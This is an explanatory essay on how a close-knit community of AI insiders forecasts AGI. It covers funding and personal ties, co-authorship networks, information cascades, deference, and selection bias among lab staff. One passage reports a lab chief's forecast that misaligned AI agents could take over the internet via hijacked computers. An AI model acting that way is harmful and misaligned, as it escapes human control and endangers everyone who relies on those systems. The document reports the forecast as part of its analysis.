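# Epistemic risks in small insider communities that forecast world-changing technology

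## Who forecasts advanced AI, and how closely they are connected

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of when AI systems will reach some level of ability and what will happen when they do. Many of the best-known forecasts come from insiders, people who work on the technology or in the close circle around it. Some insiders work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work for non-profits that try to make AI safe, or for the donors who fund those non-profits. They write on the same web forums and often know one another personally. This closeness creates an epistemic risk (a risk to the accuracy of people's beliefs), because the group may come to share a belief that its evidence does not support.

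The forecasts are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most human intellectual work. A system that could take over the work of a company's accountants, lawyers and programmers would be AGI, but a program that only plays the board game Go would not, however well it plays. Some definitions are stricter. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts published by the non-profit FAR.AI, the interviewer asked about AI that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a human. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually given as a median year, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The interviewer cited a timeline from Metaculus, a website where people post predictions, which then had a median of 2031.

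Large decisions now rest on such forecasts. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that they wanted the option of a slowdown later, not an immediate one. They made the request because they forecast that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then become too fast for humans to control.

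In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Part of his case is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He predicts that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies joined the call within days. Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so a needless slowdown would mean more deaths. But a forecast that puts the danger too late would leave no time for safeguards.

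### Size, location and money

Counts of the group are rough because it has no formal boundary. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. For each organisation, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. The total is probably too low. Readers were surprised that he credited Anthropic with only 40 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind with 30. One noticed that his figures for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the true number might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. McAleese replied that a change in his model explained part of the rise.

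The labs employ far more people than that, though most of them do other work. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Many of the new jobs are commercial. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's vacancies, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the labs' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A fair guess for the total number of insiders is a few thousand, though the true number could be much lower or higher.

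Nearly half of the roughly 604 technical posts in McAleese's table are at organisations with headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Eight Bay Area organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, account for 173 posts, and four in London, including Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute, account for 109. Some of the people in these posts work in other offices.

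Much of the money also comes from one source, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The grant-maker has close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks the causes where money does the most good and ranks extinction risk from AI among the most important. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so the magazine had no obvious motive to exaggerate the field's dependence on its funder. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

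Coefficient Giving has its own view on the question its grantees study. *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for people to found new safety initiatives, opens with the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI." An applicant who doubted that such AI was coming would find it hard to write a proposal that fit the call. Many donors also have a financial stake in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) listed lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of safety money, and suspected that the large individual donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

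People in this field have personal ties as well as financial ones. Transformer's most detailed example is METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The magazine's sources generally thought that people handled such overlaps in good faith. Transformer also found that almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab.

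### How closed the field is

Much of the group's discussion takes place on LessWrong, a web forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately, and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Working professionally on AI alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) is not enough. When the AI professor David Krueger asked colleagues outside universities why they did not publish in academic venues, one answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

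Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors (2024) have studied this circle as social scientists. In a summary of their research published by CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, they argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They describe four sites where its members make and spread their beliefs: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Activity at one site contributes to the others. A student might choose a career in AI safety because of a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon, then publish research on a forum that informs the next forecast. They also observe that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives their views a lasting place in public debate. Their work describes the community's practices and establishes that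 the same people recruit, forecast and do the research, but it does not assess whether the forecasts are any good.

Two other studies measured how closely the field is connected. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 people at 363 institutions. Over 95% of these people were connected to one another, either directly or through a chain of co-authors. People who had moved between institutions, often from a university to a company in mid-career, made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of those who most often lay on the shortest path between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but ranked well below the leading universities on a measure of how central an institution is to the network. The students concluded that the labs are more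 insular than the universities.

The way the students chose papers weakens the result. They wanted the works that practitioners regard as the canon, so they picked papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and drawing on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and expert reading lists. A canon that a community picks for itself is likely to look well connected. One reader estimated that adding papers from the field's training fellowships would bring the total to between 400 and 500. The students also have not yet compared the field with another, so their figures don't show whether 95% is unusual.

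Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with a much larger sample, 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. "Safety" here covers the control of powerful systems and catastrophic risk, and "ethics" covers present harms such as bias and unfairness. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. Five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the two labels had been assigned at random.

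Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people bridge the gap, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled at random, so most of it comes from a few very prolific co-authors. The study also leaves out preprints, industry reports and forum posts, where insiders publish much of their work, and it measures distance from one neighbouring field, not from sceptics about AGI. It does show that safety researchers seldom write with the colleagues who would be most likely to question their priorities.

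### What can go wrong in a close group

An independent impression is what someone would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, giving no weight to who else believes it. Deference is moving one's belief towards another person's because of who they are, without assessing their reasons. For example, if a researcher studies trends in AI performance and predicts AGI by 2040, that is her independent impression. If she then hears that a famous lab scientist expects it by 2030 and moves to 2035 without knowing the scientist's reasons, the five-year move is deference. It would have been ordinary learning if she had examined the scientist's argument and found it sound. Deference is often sensible, as when a patient trusts a doctor, but it does harm when the researcher tells others "2035" and they take it for a separate opinion. *Big Picture AI Safety* tried to avoid this by asking interview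 participants to answer from their own model of the world and not to defer.

The epistemic risk takes three forms. One is correlated error, a mistake that many people share because their beliefs have a common source. Averaging many forecasts normally cancels individual mistakes, but it cannot cancel a shared one. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, then the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

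σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With independent errors (ρ = 0), a thousand forecasters are a thousand times better than one by this measure. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about ten independent forecasters, and with a correlation of 0.5 about two. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, gave a possible example of correlated error. He recalled that, not long before, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. By the time of the interviews, they expected it to resemble a language model, and Filan wondered whether they were making the same mistake again. The progress of language models since then makes his doubt look weaker, but the latest success is a real common influence on forecasts, as he suggested.

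The second form, overconfidence, is more certainty than the evidence warrants. It follows easily from correlated error when people treat each colleague's agreement as independent confirmation. The third is slow correction, in which the group keeps a belief, or changes it too little, after the evidence changes. This can make forecasts too cautious as well as too bold. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months for years, however often she updated her predictions. A forecaster who adjusts fully should be surprised about equally often in both directions.

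Close ties among forecasters do not alone show that a forecast is wrong. People who work in the same building may agree because they influence one another, or because they have all seen the same good evidence, such as the performance of a model their company has not released. Their agreement supports a forecast to the extent that they are more likely to agree when it is right than when it is wrong. If they would agree 90% of the time when a forecast was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, their agreement should triple the odds an outsider gives it. If social pressure raised the second figure to 80%, their agreement should still raise the odds, but only by an eighth, and the outsider would have to judge the forecast mostly on other evidence.

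Members of a close group don't always agree. The interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity and too little independent thought among their field's mistakes, yet the interviewer found more dissent than expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four leaned towards something quite different. But all the interviewees accepted to some degree that AI might threaten human existence. Outsiders have also been slow to take the field seriously. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe", and it has since become a sought-after subject in computer science departments. This change in attention does not prove the early insiders right, but an observer who had dismissed them for their closeness would have missed a question that many universities now take seriously.

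Three mechanisms can make a group agree more than the evidence justifies. In an information cascade, people rationally copy those who spoke earlier, whatever their own evidence suggests, so the group gets no new evidence. In selection by belief, people join, stay in or leave a group because of what they already believe. In reputational lock-in, people are reluctant to revise or contradict a belief because their standing, money or friendships depend on it.

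## Information cascades: how agreement can outrun evidence

An information cascade can form among people who reason well and want only to be right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) illustrates this with an academic paper under review. Referees cannot judge a paper's quality perfectly, so a referee who learns that another journal has rejected it should lean towards rejecting it too. If she does reject it, a third referee who hears of both decisions has even more reason to do the same. A good paper might never be published because the first referee made a mistake, even though all the later referees acted reasonably.

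### The model, person by person

In the model, a forecast is equally likely at the start to be true or false. People announce one after another whether they endorse it. Each person has a private signal, which is the evidence they have before looking at what others think. Each signal independently points to the right answer with probability p, which is above one half. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a fair coin.

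Ann speaks first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Everyone who hears her can infer what that signal was. Suppose she endorses the forecast. If Bob's signal is also favourable, he endorses it too. If his signal is unfavourable, it exactly cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin to decide.

Carol speaks third. If Ann and Bob have both endorsed the forecast, she knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was, though he may have had an unfavourable one and tossed a coin. Now suppose that Carol's own signal is unfavourable. It cancels Ann's signal, which leaves her with Bob's endorsement. Bob would endorse the forecast with probability (1 + p)/2 if it were true and (2 − p)/2 if it were false. Carol should therefore believe that it is true with probability

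(1 + p)/2 ÷ [(1 + p)/2 + (2 − p)/2] = (1 + p)/3.

Lecture notes from Ohio State University on the 1992 paper *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* give the same probability that the forecast is right. This probability is above one half whenever p is. With p = 0.7 it is about 57%, so Carol endorses the forecast even though her own evidence counts against it.

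Dan, who speaks fourth, hears three endorsements. But he knows that Carol would have endorsed the forecast whatever her signal, so her answer gives him no information. He is in the same position Carol was in and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him, and this repetition is the cascade.

If Ann and Bob both reject the forecast, a cascade of rejections starts in the same way. If they disagree, Carol can infer that their signals cancelled, so she relies only on her own signal, as Ann did. The lecture notes compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one side leads by two points. A cascade usually starts soon. With p = 0.7, the chance that none has started is 21% after two people and about 0.04% after ten.

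The accuracy of the whole line now follows. If the forecast is true, Ann and Bob both endorse it with probability p(1 + p)/2 and both reject it with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. In the remaining cases the next pair starts again with the same odds. The probability that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore

P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

With p = 0.7, the two probabilities are 0.595 and 0.195, and a long line of people ends up right about 75% of the time. One person alone would be right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three people who had not consulted one another would be right 78% of the time, more often than a line of a million people, and a vote of 11 would be right about 92% of the time.

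Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Welch and a colleague (2021) reviewed three decades of this research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. The review compares the line with one in which everyone can see all earlier signals. A group that sees every signal would eventually become certain of the truth. A group that sees only actions always gets less than half of that possible improvement over one person's signal, and with p = 0.7 it gets about 18%. The review also describes real people ignoring their own evidence. In field experiments, financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals. Transplant patients have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

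### Trusted first speakers

Now suppose that everyone trusts Ann slightly more than anyone else. If Bob's signal contradicts hers, he copies her instead of tossing a coin, because her evidence outweighs his. Carol therefore learns nothing from his answer, and she and everyone after her copy Ann too. The group's answer now depends on one person's evidence, and its accuracy falls from about 75% to about 70%. Bikhchandani and colleagues called people like Ann fashion leaders. They proved that everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first speaker were slightly less accurate than the others instead of slightly more.

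Copying an expert can still make sense. If Ann were right 80% of the time, the people who copied her would be too, which is better than an ordinary cascade. The harm comes from copying a leader whose advantage is small or imagined. The 1992 paper also concedes that a completely decisive first speaker is often unrealistic, and that in practice early speakers are more likely to have disproportionate influence.

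One remedy is to have the most senior people speak last. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from least to most senior. Stubborn people can also help. If everyone in Bob's position overrated their own evidence a little and followed it instead of tossing a coin, later people could infer their signals exactly, and with p = 0.7 the cascade would be right about 84% of the time. A forecaster who refuses to defer may therefore help the group even when refusing makes their own view less accurate.

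A critic of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave a possible example from AI in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky's post known as "Death with Dignity" expressed the view that everyone was almost certain to die soon. The critic argued that the same post by another writer would have had nowhere near as much impact. Because the post contained no substantial arguments, the critic took its impact as a sign of how much people deferred to Yudkowsky. The critic was relying on an impression of the community's reaction and did not measure it. Yudkowsky later published a post that did contain substantial arguments, so readers who agreed with him after that may have had better reasons.

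### Why cascades break, and how reasons prevent them

A cascade contains the evidence of very few people, however many join it. With p = 0.7, the endorsements of Ann and Bob should make a listener 75% confident in the forecast. The ten-thousandth person should also start at 75%, since nobody after Bob has revealed anything. If someone then publishes a test result that counts against the forecast and is as reliable as one private signal, a person whose own signal is also unfavourable should put the forecast's chances at 36% and reject it, while a person with a favourable signal should still endorse it. The cascade ends because people are acting on their own evidence again.

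A cascade is easier to correct than agreement that comes from punishing dissenters or from a wish to conform, because it doesn't usually harden as more people join, as those kinds of agreement do. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional public news affects a line of 1,000 people whose signals are 75% accurate. Without news, the line ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. One piece of news on average raises this to 86%, and ten pieces raise it to 98%. Someone with unusually strong private evidence can also break a cascade. In AI, that might be an engineer who has worked with an unreleased model.

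AI forecasters receive a lot of public news, so a wrong cascade among them should not last long if the news is relevant to what they are forecasting. But much of it is only indirectly relevant. For example, a new model's score on a programming test is good evidence about present ability but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Sharing reasons prevents the problem more directly. If Bob had described his evidence, Carol would have known whether he had tossed a coin. If Carol had described hers, Dan would have learned that it was unfavourable even though she endorsed the forecast. Later people would still come to agree, but based on more and more evidence. Sharing reasons works only if people describe their evidence honestly and listeners have time to examine it.

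Detailed answers have some of the same benefit. A "yes" could come from someone who is 51% sure or 99% sure, whereas a probability shows the difference. In the later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades do not occur when people can answer anywhere on a continuous scale and their answers respond to their private signals. But a coarse scale can reveal even less than a yes or no. Suppose people can answer only 0%, 50% or 100%, and the penalty is the square of the error. With p = 0.7, the first person does best to answer 50% whatever her signal, so nobody learns anything from her or from anyone after her.

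The strict cascade model fits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave a university for an AI safety organisation or sign an open letter, better than it fits AI timelines, which are numbers. But even a precise timeline can rest on deference that listeners don't see, so they may count the same evidence more than once.

### Other reasons for agreement

Suppose five researchers all predict AGI by 2030. They may share evidence, such as measurements of AI progress. A flaw in those measurements would then cause correlated errors in their forecasts, even if none of them copied another.

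A critic saw this danger in the reception of a paper by the testing group METR, which measured the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. In a post titled *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, the critic complained that people who already expected AGI before 2030 were leaning on the paper too heavily. The main target was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. Some of its writers answered that they had not relied mainly on METR's paper. In 2026 the critic added a note to the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The episode shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether people are relying too much on one source. A source that many people share may also be a good one.

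Double counting is a different mistake, in which people treat repetitions of the same evidence as independent evidence. Perhaps only one of the five researchers has evidence and the other four are repeating it. If that evidence is 70% reliable and the claim was as likely as not beforehand, a listener should be 70% confident, but one who mistakes the five for independent witnesses would be about 99% confident. People in a true cascade don't make this mistake, because they know that the followers have added no evidence. Double counting therefore explains a group's near-certainty on thin evidence better than a cascade does.

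Under social pressure, some of the five might privately expect 2045 but say 2030 to protect a job or a friendship. An anonymous survey could reveal this, whereas people in a cascade would give the same answer in private. Groupthink, a term popularised by the psychologist Irving Janis, describes a close-knit group whose members want unanimity so much that they stop looking for flaws and alternatives. They may sincerely believe in 2030, but they have not examined the evidence against it, so they need someone to bring in objections, and comparing notes among themselves would not help much. A real group can have several of these problems at once.

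### Whom AI forecasters defer to

A well-known warning about AI timelines, Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), is mainly about double counting. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quoted timelines had formed independent impressions. If so, people were treating one another's views as separate evidence when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Ten was an illustration, and Clarke had no data for it. Clarke feared that people would become overconfident, and that the community would think it had largely settled the question because its members kept hearing the same answers. Clarke proposed that people say whose view they had adopted, for example that they were deferring to Ajeya Cotra because she seemed to have thought about it most.

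One reader replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI would soon pass a certain threshold. Most gave no reason except that smart people they trusted believed it. When the reader asked some of those smart people, they also cited others, and the chain led back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The reader had forgotten the threshold but recalled that AI passed it about a year later. If the memory is accurate, the dozen opinions were really one, and it was correct. Hassabis was in a good position to know, so copying him worked, but hearing the prediction from a dozen people should not have made anyone more confident than hearing it from him alone.

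*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most frequent answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, meaning their own independent impressions. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Cotra had written a long report for Open Philanthropy that estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparing it with biological brains and evolution.

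The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the work on *AI 2027*), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Each came up about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Clarke and McCaffary judged that the views of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano depended on similar assumptions or arguments, and grouped the three together in a second analysis. Someone who consulted all three would therefore have heard fewer than three independent opinions.

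These results support a weaker version of Clarke's suspicion. A few people had great influence, but many respondents said they relied on their own judgement. Whether they did is uncertain. Clarke and McCaffary recruited them through Clarke's post about deference, which probably attracted people who had thought about the subject. They did not ask respondents how much weight they gave each view, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much study makes an impression independent rather than deferential. One reader suspected that people like to claim a view of their own even in an anonymous survey. Another pointed out that some of the people named less often probably deferred to the famous ones, in which case the survey understates deference.

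More recently, individual forecasters have described deferring to others. Cotra wrote that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to similar engineers there and at METR, who have more hands-on experience with the best AI systems. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's boost to the speed of programmers at AI companies was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the boost doubled about every three and a half months, but he chose five months because he was "partly deferring" to Greenblatt and to his colleague Eli Lifland.

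Two of the people others deferred to in 2022 now defer in part to the same person. This could be a new bottleneck, but it is less dangerous than the hidden deference that Clarke described. Kokotajlo published the number he used and his reason for adjusting it, so a reader can remove the adjustment. Greenblatt has said that he usually publishes probabilities close to his own view before deference, to avoid cascades. He adds that he can't completely separate the two, because he formed his views by talking to many people.

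### Forecasts that moved together, 2023 to 2026

If forecasters copy one another, their timelines should move together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published timelines of 15 forecasters and groups, including Dario Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Cotra, Greenblatt, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Metaculus community. The forecasts are for when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

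From 2023 to early 2025, most of the group moved their forecasts earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu was among the exceptions. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that is itself one of the 15, chose forecasters who had published at least two precise timelines and whose records it thought were good, so the 15 are not a random sample. It also had to stretch some definitions of AGI to make them comparable. The 15 are not independent either. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on *AI 2027* together. As *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, members of the effective altruism and LessWrong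 communities use Metaculus heavily, so its median may partly repeat their views.

Both copying and news could produce these shared movements. The reversals do not show which was responsible, because a cascade can also reverse when a little public news arrives. Forecasters' explanations are more informative. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues listed their reasons for moving their forecasts earlier: METR's measurements showed faster progress than they had expected, Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, and its programming tool was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after release.

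The forecasters also gave a little weight to the opinions of some researchers they respected at AI companies, who still expected AI to automate AI research even sooner. They argued that if nobody at those companies expected full automation of programming by 2029, this would be a good reason to doubt it, so the opinions of those who did expect it had to count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is sound if the researchers have evidence of their own, but it fails to the extent that they got their forecasts from one another or from *AI 2027*.

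People may be mistaken about why they changed their minds, so a check from outside the circle is valuable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides one. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on general subjects). In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale of technological importance where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10.

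The institute had answers from both dates for 264 experts and superforecasters. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters, whom the institute did not choose for any connection to AI, raised their average more than the insiders did. This suggests that both groups were responding to the same news. For example, while the second survey was under way, METR reported that a new Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a human about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Three weeks earlier, the best figure had been an hour and a half.

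The check is limited because the question was about AI's impact rather than the date of AGI, the changes were small, and some of the panel had surely read the insiders' forecasts. The outsiders also remain much more cautious about dates. When the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming this happened before 2100, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition was demanding, which explains part of the gap with insiders. The news of 2026 can explain why both groups moved in the same direction, but not why they started so far apart. Copying within either group may have contributed to that initial gap.

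Better data could help distinguish forecasters who are copying colleagues from those who are responding to news. The exact date of each change would show whether forecasters move after a new model appears or after a prominent colleague publishes a new timeline. FutureSearch rounded all forecasts to four dates to make its chart readable, so its comparison cannot show who moved first. Regular records of each forecaster's independent impression alongside their final view would be even more useful. News should change both, so a change in only the final view after a colleague's announcement would indicate deference.

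A reader of Clarke's post proposed an experiment that could measure deference directly by asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and then asking again. In simple cases, researchers could compare the second answer with a correct one. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, one person's evidence alone would raise it to 60%, and another person's independent evidence alone would raise it to 70%. Together, the evidence should raise it to about 78%. If the first person moved only to 70%, they would have discarded their own evidence in favour of the other person's.

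### Published arguments and unspoken forecasts

One objection is that AI forecasters publish long arguments for their views, which is much closer to sharing their signals than to saying only yes or no. The AI Futures Project puts its model online and lets readers enter their own assumptions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post on AI's progress in programming, presents the evidence against shorter timelines as well as the evidence for them. A reader who works through such material can form an independent impression, even if it ends up close to the writer's.

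This objection is strong for the few people who build and criticise the models, but weaker for the many who quote the results. One reader of Clarke's post warned that people who hear a date along with some technical reasons can accept the date out of deference to the speaker, while thinking that the reasons convinced them. People also hear a filtered set of arguments, since few speakers volunteer the counterarguments they know. Another reader worried about the opposite of deference, in which the community becomes more confident in short timelines because a sceptic it dislikes, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, has argued against them. A pure cascade therefore seems unlikely among the leading forecasters, but double counting among their audience remains plausible.

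Cascades may also make forecasts too cautious. In an online debate when the best-known estimate was still around 2050, one participant objected to calling 20 years a "long" timeline. He worried about cascades because he had seen almost no solid public defence of shorter timelines. The forecaster he was answering agreed that cascades were a big problem but thought they had made timelines too long. In this forecaster's poll of readers, the timelines people reached independently were shorter than those they held after taking account of other people's views. He added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet, partly because outsiders thought the idea was crazy and partly because they feared their arguments might be dangerous to publish.

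The forecaster himself called this evidence weak, and the people he polled were readers of his own post. But Greenblatt has more recently reported a similar effect, in which taking other people's views into account makes his median somewhat later. If many forecasters adjust this way, their published timelines are later than their own evidence suggests, and an outsider who moves them even later to correct for insiders' enthusiasm could be making the same adjustment twice.

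## Selection by belief: who joins the labs and who leaves

A group can also come to share an unusual belief without its members copying one another. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, whether to build it or to make it safe, than people who think it is far off. If enough people choose their jobs this way, a lab's staff will have an unusual view of the future even if nobody learned anything by joining.

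### How selection alone creates a gap

Suppose many AI researchers know the same evidence but judge it differently, because some are more optimistic by temperament or draw different lessons from the history of technology. Their estimates of the chance of AGI within ten years follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Everyone whose estimate is above 45% joins a lab, and everyone else stays outside. These numbers are illustrative.

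The cut-off is one standard deviation above the average, so about 16% of the researchers join. The average answer among them is

30 + 15 × φ(1) / [1 − Φ(1)] = 30 + 15 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 53%,

where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above its centre, and 1 − Φ(1) is the share of people beyond that point. The researchers who stay outside average about 26%. Anyone who compared the two groups would find a gap of 27 points, although the average of the whole profession is still 30%.

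The joiners also agree with one another more closely than members of the profession as a whole do, with a standard deviation of about 7 points instead of 15. This is only because the doubters did not join, but a visitor to the lab might take the agreement as a sign of strong evidence.

Real career choices depend on much more than a person's forecast. In 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million (in 2015 dollars), roughly five times as much as the best-paid academics, so many people surely had reasons to move that had nothing to do with AGI. If ρ is the correlation between a person's forecast and whatever decides who joins, the gap between the joiners' average and the profession's is only ρ times what it would be if forecasts alone decided. With ρ = 0.3 and the same share joining, the lab's average is about 37%. A smaller group can be more extreme. If only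 one researcher in a hundred joins, the same weak correlation gives an average of 42%.

Selection explains why the two groups disagree, but not which one is right. If the researchers are equally informed and equally good judges, the best estimate is the average of all their estimates, and the joiners' estimate is 23 points too high. But some people may judge the evidence better than others. If those who first saw how far language models would go also joined the labs, the labs would have ended up with the better forecasters.

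### Separating selection from its rivals

Three other things could make insiders' forecasts differ from outsiders'. Insiders may have private information. Colleagues may influence them after they join, through argument, deference or social pressure. They may also have a financial interest, since many own shares in companies whose value depends on what AI will be able to do.

The most useful evidence would come from surveying the same people before and after they join a lab. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that future joiners give AGI within ten years an average chance of 45% before they join and 53% a year afterwards. Over the same period, people who never join move from 28% to 31% because of public news. Selection accounts for 17 points of the final 22-point gap, because that difference existed before anyone joined. The other 5 points must come from some combination of private information,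 influence and financial interest. The first survey would have to take place well before people apply, because friends at a lab may influence them before they work there.

If private information explains why insiders' forecasts differ from outsiders', then outsiders' forecasts should move towards insiders' once a lab releases a model and outsiders can see what insiders saw. A survey could also compare staff who use unreleased models with colleagues who do not. If recruits without access to secrets still drift towards their team's view, their colleagues' influence is the likelier explanation.

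The effect of financial interest on belief is hard to isolate. Someone who expects AGI soon will value a lab's shares more highly and be readier to accept them as pay, so shareholders may be more optimistic than non-shareholders even if owning shares doesn't affect what anyone believes. Following the same people before and after they sell their shares would be a better test than comparing the two groups.

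Nobody appears to have published a survey that follows people as they join the labs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) comes closest. It reports that forecasts of human-level AI stayed stable over three years among a subset of machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and it calls for longer studies of more people. If individual forecasts are usually this stable, a large gap between groups probably comes more from who is in them than from people changing their minds. But the second survey took place in 2019, before ChatGPT gave people reason to reconsider their forecasts.

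### Older evidence: the optimists of AGI research

The best-known analysis of this bias, now mainly of historical interest, is *Selection bias from optimistic experts* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The analysis used a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, to compare people who worked specifically on AGI with other AI researchers. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner.

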